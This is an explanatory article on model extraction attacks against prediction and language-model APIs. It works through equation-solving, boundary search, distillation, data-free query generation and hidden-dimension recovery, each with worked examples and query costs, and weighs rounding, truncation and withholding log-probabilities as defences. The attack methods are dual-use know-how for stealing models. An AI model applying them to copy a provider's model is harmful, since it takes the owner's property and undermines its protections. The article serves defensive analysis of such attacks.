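# Rounding, truncating and withholding confidence scores and log-probabilities to hinder model extraction

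## What a model API returns and what an extractor takes from it

Model extraction means learning a model's behaviour, weights or skills by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. The model being studied, called the target model, normally runs on its owner's servers. Outsiders reach it through an API, an interface that accepts a request from a customer's program and returns a result. Since outsiders see only the results, an owner worried about copying can make them less informative. The owner can round the probabilities, list only the largest few, return only a label or text, or switch off logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen words more or less likely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave the problem much of its present form in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that hosted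 customers' models, then rebuilt those models from the answers alone. The copies matched the originals on every input they tested.

### From input to answer

Take an image classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, and send it one photograph. The network computes a raw score for each class, its logit. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and −1. Logits can take any value and add up to nothing in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

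$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^2 = 7.389$, $e^1 = 2.718$ and $e^{-1} = 0.368$, which sum to 10.475. Dividing each by that sum gives confidence scores of 0.7054 for cat, 0.2595 for dog and 0.0351 for fox, so the label is cat.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so logits of 7, 6 and 4 give the same three probabilities. The differences between logits can still be recovered. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.7054/0.2595 is 1, which is the difference between the cat and dog logits. Anyone who has all the scores at full precision can therefore compute the logits up to that constant.

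How much of this the customer sees is up to the provider. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five levels of access: the label, the label with its score, the top-k scores (only the k most likely classes), all scores, and raw logits. Rounding cuts across these levels, since an API can round whatever it reports. Back in 2016 BigML gave confidence scores to 5 decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. For the photograph, the range looks like this:

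| What the API returns | The answer | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logits, 16 digits | 2, 1, −1 | about 160 bits |
| All scores, 16 digits | 0.7053845…, 0.2594964…, 0.0351190… | about 106 bits |
| All scores, 5 decimals | 0.70538, 0.25950, 0.03512 | about 34 bits |
| All scores, 2 decimals | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | about 14 bits |
| Top class with its score, 2 decimals | cat, 0.71 | under 8 bits |
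| Label only | cat | 1.6 bits |

The last column is roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of different answers the API could have sent. Each decimal digit carries 3.32 bits, and only two of three scores that sum to 1 can vary independently. These values are upper limits, because an outsider who already expected "cat" learns much less from any row. A bit of information about one photograph may also reveal very little about the model's weights.

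Rounding mostly removes information about the unlikely classes. The two-decimal scores add up to 1.01, which is harmless, and they still put the logit gap between cat and dog very close to 1. The gap between dog and fox is really 2, but scores of 0.26 and 0.04 fit any gap between about 1.73 and 2.02. With one decimal, the fox score becomes 0.0 and its logit could be arbitrarily low. Truncating to the top two of three classes hides nothing if the scores are at full precision, because the missing score is 1 minus the sum of the other two.

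### One token at a time

A language model ends with the same steps over a much longer list. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as softmax(W·g(x)), where the network g turns the prompt x into an internal vector and the matrix W turns that vector into logits. The vector's length, called the hidden dimension, is far smaller than the vocabulary. Qwen3-0.6B, the small open model used for most of the experiments in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), has a hidden dimension of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. After softmax, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it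 to the text and repeats the process.

APIs that expose these probabilities usually report them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities, so 0 means certainty and lower values mean less likely tokens. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), the prompt asked gpt-4o-mini to classify a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as Technology, Politics, Sports or Art. "Art" had a log-probability of −0.0281 and "Sports" −4.2781, which correspond to probabilities of 97.23% and 1.39%. The remaining 1.4% is divided among all the other tokens in the vocabulary, and the customer cannot see how.

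Subtracting one log-probability from the other gives 4.25, the gap between the two logits. Every such gap between alternatives printed in the OpenAI examples is a multiple of 0.125, to within the last printed digit. A common 16-bit number format has that spacing for values between 16 and 32, so low-precision arithmetic is the most likely cause. Whatever the cause, these log-probabilities are printed with about eight digits but carry far fewer digits of information. An API's rounding step is the spacing between the values it can report, and an API may have one that its provider has not announced.

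A full list of log-probabilities from the language model Qwen3-0.6B would contain 151,936 numbers, or nearly 5 million bits at 32 bits each. But W computes all of them from 1,024 numbers, so the list would give someone who already knew W only about 33,000 bits of new information. A top-20 list for one position contains under 1,000 bits. One sampled token can reveal at most 17.2 bits, and part of that comes from the random draw rather than from the model. A worked solution of 500 tokens can therefore reveal at most 8,600 bits, more than eight times as many as the top-20 list. The solution also shows the model doing the task, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

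### What the extractor wants

The extractor may only want a copy that behaves like the target. Such a copy can be judged by its accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the right label, or by its agreement, the share on which it gives the same label as the target, mistakes included. Much of the literature calls agreement "fidelity". If the target is right 90% of the time, a copy that is always right agrees with it on only 90% of inputs. An extractor who wants to stop paying per query cares about accuracy, while one who plans to get spam past a filter needs agreement, because the plan relies on the filter's own errors.

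On ordinary inputs, a copy's accuracy and its agreement with the target are often close. Jagielski and colleagues trained a target on photographs of house numbers, where it reached 97.36% accuracy. They then built a copy using 250 queries and a large stock of unlabelled images, and it scored 95.82% on accuracy and 96.38% on agreement. But agreement depends heavily on which inputs are used to measure it, so a claim of "99% agreement" means little unless it specifies them. In another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, they trained copies with the target's own training set and training recipe. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of images altered to cause errors, and 60.2% of random inputs. Even with the same starting weights and the same order of training examples, agreement on the test images was only 93.7%. Because agreement can vary with the inputs, Tramèr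 and colleagues report it both for inputs that resemble the training data and for points spread evenly over the whole input space.

Exact weight recovery aims to obtain the parameters themselves, but outputs alone cannot determine them uniquely, because different weights can compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out changes no output. The realistic aim is therefore a network whose outputs equal the target's everywhere and whose weights differ from the target's only by such changes. Recovering such a network requires far more from the API. The attack on deep ReLU networks in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) assumes complete raw outputs, 64-bit arithmetic, a known architecture and freedom to query any input. Attacks of this sort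 rely on small differences between the outputs for neighbouring inputs, so every digit that rounding removes is information they could have used.

Some extractors want only a single fact about a model, so a copy's accuracy and agreement don't measure their success. The main example is the hidden dimension, because it is a clue to a model's total size, which companies tend to keep secret. W turns the short hidden vector into a long list of logits, so all of a language model's logit lists lie in a space with no more dimensions than the hidden vector has. An outsider who collects enough lists can count those dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to confirm hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models. They also recovered W for both, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. The attack needed either log-probabilities together with logit bias, or full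 log-probabilities.

The last thing an extractor can take is the target's skills. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats it as a normal way to build cheaper models and separates authorized from adversarial use. The student can train on soft targets, meaning full or partial probability distributions, or simply on sampled text. Text alone seems to teach the student a lot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Claude's API does not return log-probabilities. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds no evidence that distillers obtain token-level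 probabilities; they collect the sort of output that any customer can get.

Nie and colleagues found that a student model can match a teacher's probabilities closely without acquiring all of its skill. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then trained students from the untrained version with different kinds of access to the improved one. Training on top-k scores closed 12% of the gap, so that student solved about 9% of problems. Full logits closed 56% of the gap, for a score of about 27%, and the teacher's written solutions closed 96%, for a score of about 43%. The student trained on full logits fell well short of the teacher even though it matched the teacher's next-token probabilities almost perfectly. However, the students with logits saw them only for the prompts, never for the teacher's own solutions, and the experiment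 used one very small model. The results show that text alone can transfer a skill, but not that log-probabilities add nothing once the student has the text.

A restriction can therefore work well against one of these aims and do nothing against another. Concealing a model's hidden dimension does not stop someone from distilling the model, and an extractor may still be able to make a usable copy from an API that returns only labels.

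### Why publish scores at all

Customers use log-probabilities for several tasks. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google guide for developers, suggests accepting a classification only when the model's confidence passes some threshold, such as 90%, and sending a case to a person when the top two log-probabilities are close. It also describes using log-probabilities to suggest the next word as someone types and to check whether retrieved documents support an answer. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, adds ranking, evaluation and forcing output into a fixed format.

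But returning this information also creates a risk of extraction, and providers have acted on that risk in at least one clear case. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make it harder. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) argues that distillation gives companies a similar reason to hide token probabilities and to summarize a model's reasoning instead of showing it.

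Access to log-probabilities has been shrinking. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, still offers up to 20 log-probabilities per position and a logit bias between −100 and 100. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the log-probability settings unless they turn reasoning off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow reasoning to be turned off. Google presented log-probabilities as a new feature of Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025. A developer who posts as J_Kvt later asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them, by design. It gave no reason, so preventing extraction is only a plausible motive. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists log-probability and logit bias requests as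 ignored. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, returned log-probabilities, with limits of 5, 8 or 20 tokens depending on the provider. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that researchers who compare models can no longer count on having log-probabilities.

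Whether a restriction is worth imposing depends on how much harder it makes extraction, in queries, money or quality of the result, and on what honest users lose. Both vary with the restriction and the extractor's aim. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out early on that a reduced API must still be useful to paying customers. If a provider rounds to one decimal place, a reported 0.9 covers everything from 0.85 to 0.95, so a customer can't tell whether the score meets a 90% threshold.

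## Rounding and truncating classifier confidence scores

Rounding hinders an attacker who solves equations for a model's parameters more than one who trains a new network to imitate the model, because solving the equations requires precise scores, while imitation works with much rougher ones.

### Solving for the parameters

The simplest attack of Tramèr and colleagues works on logistic regression, a two-class model that every prediction service they reviewed offered. The model multiplies each of the input's d features by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

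$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

The left side is the log-odds, which equals the difference between the two classes' logits. The extractor chooses x and reads p from the API, so only the d weights and the bias are unknown. Each answer gives one linear equation, and d+1 linearly independent equations determine all the unknowns.

Suppose a model has two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. For the input (0, 0) it returns 0.6225, whose log-odds of 0.5 equal the bias. For (1, 0) it returns 0.9241, with log-odds of 2.5, so the first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. For (0, 1) it returns 0.3775, with log-odds of −0.5, so the second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

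On six two-class data sets, two of them synthetic, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. At Google's prices at the time, the attack would have cost less than ten cents. The cost doesn't depend on how much data the target was trained on, which is a problem for a provider that hopes to earn back a large training bill through query fees.

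With more than two classes, the logarithm of the ratio between any two scores is also linear in the input. Tramèr and colleagues solved these larger systems of equations by numerical optimisation, using about one query per parameter (650 for the largest model), and the copies agreed with the targets on every input tested. Small neural networks with one hidden layer were harder to copy because the optimiser can settle on a wrong solution. For one with 2,225 parameters, a copy needed 11,125 queries to agree with it on 99.96% of test inputs.

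### What rounding does to the equations

Rounding puts a small error e into each score. The slope of the log-odds at p is 1/(p(1−p)), so the error in the log-odds is approximately

$$\frac{e}{p(1-p)}$$

Rounding to two decimals changes a score by at most 0.005. For a score of 0.5, this shifts the log-odds by at most 0.02, which hardly matters. For a score of 0.99, the error is about 0.5, or 25 times larger. This approximation is rough so close to 1, because a reported 0.99 covers true scores from 0.985 to 0.995, whose log-odds run from 4.18 to 5.29. A reported 1.00 puts no upper limit on the log-odds. Each extra decimal makes the error ten times smaller.

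In the two-feature example, rounding to two decimals turns the answers into 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. The extractor then computes weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49, all within about 2.5% of the truth. Rounding to one decimal gives 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41. These values are clearly wrong, but they would still assign most inputs to the right class, because the label depends only on whether the total is above or below zero. The extractor can reduce the error by choosing inputs that score near 0.5 and by sending more than d+1 of them, so that the errors partly cancel.

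A rounded score gives the extractor far more information than a label. A reported score of 0.73 means the log-odds are between 0.97 and 1.02, whereas the label alone shows only that they are above zero.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack on softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes) with scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect, so BigML's rounding to five gave these models no protection. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than their best attack using labels alone.

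### Finding the leaves of a decision tree

A decision tree has no such equations to solve. It asks a series of questions about an input, such as whether a size is above 40, until the input reaches an end point called a leaf. Every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same label and score, so Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf. If two inputs get the same label and the same score to five decimals, they have probably reached the same leaf.

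In one example, an input with size 50 and colour red reaches some leaf. The extractor changes the size to 0 and then to 100 and gets different answers. It then repeatedly halves the intervals to find where the answer changes, which shows that the leaf covers sizes above 40 and up to 60. Trying the other colours shows that only red stays in the leaf. Each value that led to a different leaf starts a new search, and the process ends when every leaf has been explored. BigML also answered queries with missing features by returning the score of the last node the query could reach. This let the extractor map a tree from the top down, which reduced the number of queries needed to copy one tree with 318 leaves from 101,057 to 29,609.

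When two leaves have the same label and score, the extractor can miss the question that separates them. One tree, built from a survey about steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The basic search produced a copy that agreed with it on only 92.45% of test inputs, although the top-down search still copied it perfectly. Rounding creates more duplicates. A tree with two classes and two-decimal scores has at most 202 combinations, too few to distinguish the 219 leaves of a spam filter in the same experiments.

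Rounding protected trees much better than it did logistic regression. Rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined even the top-down attack on four of the six classification trees. On the other two, the attack kept working until scores were rounded to two decimals. One of these trees had 51 classes, so labels alone would have distinguished many of its leaves. The other had only two classes, so the attack's success there is harder to explain. Rounding confidence scores did not protect regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, because each leaf's prediction was already unique.

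### Training a copy on rounded scores

Equation solving doesn't work on large image classifiers. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) found in *Knockoff Nets* that it did no better than chance on those they tested. Their own attack sends the target a large number of public photographs, records the scores, and trains a new network to give the same scores for the same photographs, without recovering the target's parameters. The photographs need not resemble the target's training data.

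One experiment tested rounding and truncation on a target that sorts pictures into the 256 object classes of the Caltech256 collection, sending it up to 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a much larger public collection. With scores rounded to two decimals, the copy kept 99% of the accuracy it had reached with full scores. Truncation lowered accuracy more, with copies keeping 96% when given the top five scores and 91% when given the top two.

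Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, found the same indifference to two-decimal rounding in an attack that uses no real images at all. It starts from random noise, trains a copy on the target's answers, uses the copy to generate images that better fit the task, and then queries the target again. Their targets classified house numbers (SVHN), small colour photographs (CIFAR10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST). The copies' accuracy was:

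| Target's data | Queries | Full scores | Two decimals | Top class and its score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | about 120 million | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR10 | about 750 million | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
| MNIST | about 120 million | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| KMNIST | about 120 million | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

The MNIST copy did almost five points better with rounded scores. Yuan and colleagues suggest that vaguer scores sometimes help training slightly, but a gap that large also suggests that results can vary by several points between runs of the attack. The half-point losses in the other rows are too small to mean much. An extractor can also tolerate losing some information per answer when it makes 120 million queries, which is 2,000 for every image in MNIST's training set. In further tests on MNIST and KMNIST, rounding to one decimal weakened the attack without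 stopping it. Rounding to zero decimals, which leaves only zeros and ones, still allowed copies with over 80% accuracy.

The reason that training tolerates rounding lies in how it uses a score. The copy learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of the mismatch between its own probabilities q and the target's reported scores y. For class k, the loss pushes on the copy's logit in proportion to

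$$q_k - y_k$$

When a copy is trained on the scores, a rounding error of 0.005 changes the gradient on the copy's logit by 0.005, whether the true score is 0.5 or 0.99. Training doesn't convert scores back into log-odds as equation solving does, so it avoids the step that magnifies errors near 0 and 1. Rounding also moves some scores up and others down, so much of the error cancels over tens of thousands of images. Since these experiments judge a copy by whether it picks the right class, small errors in its probabilities often don't affect the results.

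Rounding to one decimal can remove more information when there are many classes. A bird classifier given a photograph of a lorry may spread its probability thinly over dozens of species, and any score below 0.05 then rounds to zero. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested one-decimal rounding with 50,000 public photographs per target. The right-hand column gives the result when the extractor first tried to undo the rounding, using a method explained below.

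| Target's data | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy, full scores | Copy, one decimal | Copy, one decimal, scores re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 85.67% | 83.00% | 79.53% | 81.76% |
| CUB200 (bird species) | 200 | 82.19% | 71.28% | 63.27% | 66.33% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 75.11% | 65.96% | 63.59% | 64.83% |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 93.70% | 87.32% | 86.91% | 86.70% |

The loss was largest for the bird classifier, at eight points, and very small for CIFAR10. Both results fit the explanation above. The ImageNet photographs used against the bird classifier rarely show the species it was trained to recognize. Orekondy and colleagues found a 1% overlap between the two sets of labels, compared with 42% for Caltech256. CIFAR10 has only ten classes, so rounding to one decimal can change its scores by at most 0.5 in total.

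Rounding did more damage to an attack that starts from 1,000 real images and generates the rest by making small changes to them. Rounding to one decimal cut the Caltech256 copy's accuracy from 63.16% to 44.92% and the bird copy's from 28.48% to 10.72%, probably because near-identical images have near-identical scores and rounding hides the differences. Even without rounding, though, these copies were much worse than the ones trained on ordinary photographs, so a sensible extractor would use the photographs.

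### Working back from rounded scores

An extractor who knows the rounding rule can adjust the reported scores. Truncation is the easiest to correct for. If an API with six classes reports 0.5 and 0.3 for the top two and hides the rest, the other four scores must add up to 0.2. Yuan and colleagues assigned 0.05 to each and trained on the completed scores. Their results for reporting only the top class include this correction.

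Rounded scores need a little more work. For the photograph with true scores of 0.7054 for cat, 0.2595 for dog and 0.0351 for fox, an API that rounds to one decimal reports 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0. The extractor knows that the cat score is between 0.65 and 0.75, the dog score is between 0.25 and 0.35, the fox score is below 0.05, and the three add up to 1. If all the combinations that fit are equally likely, their average is 0.689, 0.289 and 0.022. This estimate has less than half the squared error of the rounded scores. It also gives the fox a positive probability, and so a finite logit.

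Tang and colleagues use the same idea in what they call a Bayes attack. The extractor builds a table of possible score lists and what the API would report for each, then replaces every reported answer with the average of the lists that produce it. This average has the lowest expected squared error of any guess, if the table reflects how often each list really occurs. On the three targets with 100 or more classes, the attack recovered between 38% and 64% of the accuracy the copy had lost to one-decimal rounding. It gained nothing on CIFAR10, where rounding had reduced accuracy only slightly. The experiment somewhat favours the extractor, because Tang and colleagues kept the table manageable by drawing its entries from near the true scores, which a real extractor wouldn't know.

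An extractor who solves equations can recover the missing digits more directly by sending slightly different inputs, since repeating the same input returns the same rounded score. If the extractor gradually raises one feature until the reported score changes from 0.73 to 0.74, the true score at that point is almost exactly 0.735. Halving the search interval ten times locates the change about a thousand times more finely than the rounding step, which makes up for three missing decimals. Rounding to two decimals therefore multiplies the number of queries needed to copy a logistic regression with continuous features by about ten, so a model that took 41 queries takes a few hundred, which is still a small number. Comparing inputs that are further apart also reduces the effect of rounding, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes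 an attack that uses this method to recover the exact weights of neural networks from rounded outputs.

Tang and colleagues argue that rounding scores to a fixed grid leaves too many distinct answers. They instead keep a list of past answers for each top class. When a new set of scores is within a set distance of any entries on the list, the API returns the earliest of them. Otherwise it returns the new scores and adds them to the list. Always choosing the earliest entry means that an image gets the same answer every time, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The worst-case change to an answer was 1.00 in total across all classes, the same as for one-decimal rounding on the targets with 100 or more classes. But the best attack reached 75.17% on Caltech256, against 81.76% for rounding, and 55.56% on the birds, against 66.33%. With this defence, many different inputs receive identical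 scores, which are exact for only a few of them.

Later work on defences mostly uses plain rounding as a baseline, as *QUEEN* (2024) does with rounding to one decimal. Many of the proposed replacements instead return deliberately misleading or noisy scores. Whatever happens to the scores, an extractor can ignore them and train on the label, so a provider that keeps the top class correct can't push a copy's accuracy below what labels alone allow. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, measured that limit with 50,000 queries to each of six targets. Copies trained on labels alone lost 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR10 and 23.4 points on the bird species, the largest loss of the six.

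## Copying a classifier from its labels alone

An API that returns only the predicted class reveals at most one bit per query about a two-class model, but a few hundred queries can be enough to copy a simple one. The useful information is the location of the decision boundary, where the model's label changes, because a copy with the same boundary gives the same labels. If a loan model approves an application with an income of £30,000 and rejects the same application with £20,000, its cut-off for that application lies between the two, and each further query can halve the gap. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) uses label-only access in its experiments because many real APIs return only the top prediction.

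### Searching for the boundary

Lowd and Meek turned this idea into an attack on linear classifiers in 2005. The two-feature model from the previous section labels an input positive when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero, and this time the API returns only that label. The extractor finds that (0, 0) is positive and (−1, 0) is negative, so the boundary crosses the line segment between them. The midpoint, (−0.5, 0), is negative, so the crossing lies between −0.5 and 0. Ten such halvings locate it to within a thousandth, at about x₁ = −0.25. A second search between (0, 0) and (0, 1), which is negative, finds a crossing at x₂ = 0.5.

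The total is zero at both crossings, which gives two equations:

$$-0.25\,w_1+\beta=0 \qquad\qquad 0.5\,w_2+\beta=0$$

So the first weight is 4β and the second is −2β, and β must be positive because (0, 0) has a positive label. The extractor has used 23 queries to locate the boundary, compared with three for equation solving, and still doesn't know the scale of the weights. Setting β to 0.5 gives the true weights, while setting it to 1 gives 4, −2 and 1, which produce the same label for every input but different scores. At (0, 0), the target's score is 0.62 and this copy's is 0.73. Labels alone therefore let an extractor copy all of a linear model's decisions but not its confidence scores.

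A model with more features takes more searches. Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on the two-class logistic regressions they had already copied from scores. It took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, or 50 times as many as equation solving. A 16-digit score can carry 53 bits and a two-class label only one, which gives a similar ratio, but the close match is probably partly luck.

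The attack works only on models with two classes, and only if the extractor can change each feature freely. Some services accept a category such as "red" and convert it into numerical features themselves, so the extractor can't send the in-between values that a line search needs.

### Retraining near the boundary

Both limits disappear if the extractor trains a copy on the labels instead of solving for the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the queries: at random, by line search, and by a method they called adaptive retraining, which splits the query budget into rounds. In the first round, the extractor sends random inputs to the target and trains a copy on the answers. In each later round, it picks inputs close to the copy's own boundary, where the copy is least certain, sends them to the target and retrains the copy. Inputs far from the boundary are mostly wasted,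 because the copy already labels them correctly.

Adaptive retraining needed 827 queries on average to copy the two-class models with over 99% agreement. It did better than the Lowd-Meek attack on small query budgets, but worse once the budget allowed a line search along every feature. It worked about as well when the service converted categorical inputs itself.

Models with several classes took more queries to copy. Adaptive retraining was again the best method, and with 100 queries per parameter it reached more than 99.9% agreement on every multiclass regression. This took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the largest model. Line search did no better than random inputs, possibly because it had to divide its searches among many boundaries.

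For small neural networks, neither method of choosing queries helped much. With an average of 108,200 queries per network, the copies agreed with the targets on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of inputs spread evenly over the input space. The paper prints these figures next to its symbol for error, but they only make sense as agreement. The table compares the costs at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 predictions.

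| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels | Ratio | Price of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear, adaptive retraining | 41 | 827 | 20 | $0.41 |
| Two-class linear, line search | 41 | 2,050 | 50 | $1.03 |
| Multiclass linear | 260 | 26,000 | 100 | $13 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 5,410 | 108,200 | 20 | $54 |

The ratio for neural networks makes extraction from labels look more efficient than it was, because the 5,410 queries with scores gave over 99.9% agreement. Still, withholding scores raised the price of copying a linear model only from a few cents to a few dollars, which would hardly deter anyone trying to evade a fraud detector. For neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues were unsure whether an extractor with a larger budget would save any money over paying for predictions as an ordinary customer.

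### Copying deep classifiers with pictures

The number of queries needed grows with the number of parameters, which makes this approach impractical for modern image classifiers. ResNet-34, a standard one, has about 21 million parameters. At 100 labels per parameter, the number Tramèr and colleagues used for their small networks, copying it would take 2.1 billion queries. But an extractor who only wants the right labels on ordinary photographs doesn't need to copy the boundary everywhere, and can start from a network that already recognises images.

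Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested how far this goes with labels alone. One of their targets was a ResNet-34 with 93.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The copies were smaller networks, already trained on ImageNet, which the extractor then trained further on the target's labels. The accuracy of the copies depended heavily on the pictures:

| Pictures sent to the target | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
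|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 82.31% | 92.01% | 95.29% |
| CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same ten classes | 71.32% | 84.83% | 89.43% |
| Images made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 66.06% | 73.72% | 77.10% |

The best copy was more accurate than its target. This isn't very surprising, because a classifier usually labels its own training images correctly, and the copy also had the benefit of ImageNet. The middle row is a better guide to what an outsider could do.

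Selecting images with active learning helped the weakest extractor most. Like adaptive retraining, active learning uses the current copy to choose queries. A copy trained on 10,000 generated images selected this way scored 78.51%, better than one trained on 45,000 unselected images. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries the gain was unreliable, probably because the first copy was too poor to pick useful images. An extractor with only generated images also has trouble judging how accurate its copy is. The copy trained on 45,000 generated images scored 95% on held-out generated images but 77% on real ones.

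The copies reproduced the target's mistakes much less often than its correct answers. When the copy was also a ResNet-34 and the extractor had 45,000 original images, the copy gave the same answer as the target on 98% of the inputs that the target classified correctly, but on only 21% of those it got wrong. This matters to an extractor who needs the copy to agree with the target. Oliynyk and colleagues tested only labels, so their experiment doesn't show how much better a copy trained on scores would have done.

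### Inventing the queries

An extractor with no suitable images has to make them. Random noise works poorly for all but the simplest tasks, because the target's scores on noise reveal little about how it separates a cat from a dog. When Yuan and colleagues trained copies on such scores, the copies reached 72% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 12% on CIFAR10, where guessing gives 10%.

Their ES Attack therefore improves the images between rounds of queries, using only the copy. The better of its two methods draws a random list of class probabilities, such as 60% cat and 40% dog, then adjusts the pixels of a fresh noise image 30 times to move the copy's prediction towards that list. As the copy improves, the images become more informative, although people can't recognise anything in them. One CIFAR10 copy reached 84.60% accuracy this way, against 48.73% for a copy trained on an unrelated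 public collection.

The other method trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce images that the copy confidently assigns to a chosen class. It did equally well on digits but failed on CIFAR10, with 33.44% for the same target, perhaps because the generator kept making similar images. Yuan and colleagues estimated that the whole attack would cost $30,000 for each of the simpler data sets and $187,500 for CIFAR10 at Amazon's prices.

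*Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) uses the target more directly. Its generator looks for images on which the copy and the target disagree as much as possible, since those are the ones the copy can learn most from. To improve an image x, the generator needs the gradient, meaning how the disagreement L changes as each pixel changes. The extractor can compute the copy's part of this but not the target's, and so estimates it by moving the image a small distance ε in a random direction u and querying again:

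$$\frac{L(x+\epsilon u)-L(x)}{\epsilon}$$

When the target returns scores, a small change to the input changes its output slightly, which shows the attacker which direction to move the input. When it returns only labels, the output almost always stays the same, so the target contributes nothing to the gradient estimate. If the change does cross the decision boundary, the label switches, and the estimate becomes huge but gives little information about direction.

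Later attacks avoid the problem by taking gradients only from the copy, as the ES Attack does. The target then supplies only training answers, and labels are enough for that. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) first train a generator to imitate either unrelated photographs or 50,000 computer-drawn pictures of triangles, rectangles and ellipses, so that its output has some of the structure of an image. They then train the generator to spread its images evenly across the classes, as judged by the copy, which would otherwise see hardly any examples of some classes. This balancing added about 6 points of accuracy. The attack used 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 4 billion for an earlier label-only method.

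In *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the extractor trains two copies of the target at once and uses generators to find images on which the copies disagree. These images are worth a query because at least one copy must be wrong about the target's label. The extractor doesn't need to know how many classes there are, and adds each class to the copies when the target first returns it.

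Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, instead train the generator to make images for which the copy's scores are nearly equal across classes. These images lie close to the copy's boundary, and a second objective spreads them out along it. When the copy and the target agree on an image, the image is probably some way from the target's boundary, so flipping or rotating it is unlikely to change the label. The extractor can then add the altered version to the training set without sending it to the target.

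### The price of withholding scores

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared labels with scores found that scores gave better copies. The size of the difference varies widely. The table gives the accuracy of copies in three studies that ran the same attack with labels and with scores. In one of them, *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker prompts an image generator with each class name, as in "a photo of a church", and trains the copy on 200,000 of these pictures before sending any queries to the classifier.

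| Attack | Target's data | Queries | Labels | Scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81.5% | 88.8% | 7.3 |
| Sanyal and colleagues, drawn shapes | CIFAR-10 | 8 million (scores: 20 million) | 84.5% | 91.2% | 6.7 |
| Sanyal and colleagues, unrelated photographs | CIFAR-10 | 8 million (scores: 20 million) | 92.1% | 94.0% | 1.9 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 million (scores: 20 million) | 89.3% | 94.4% | 5.1 |
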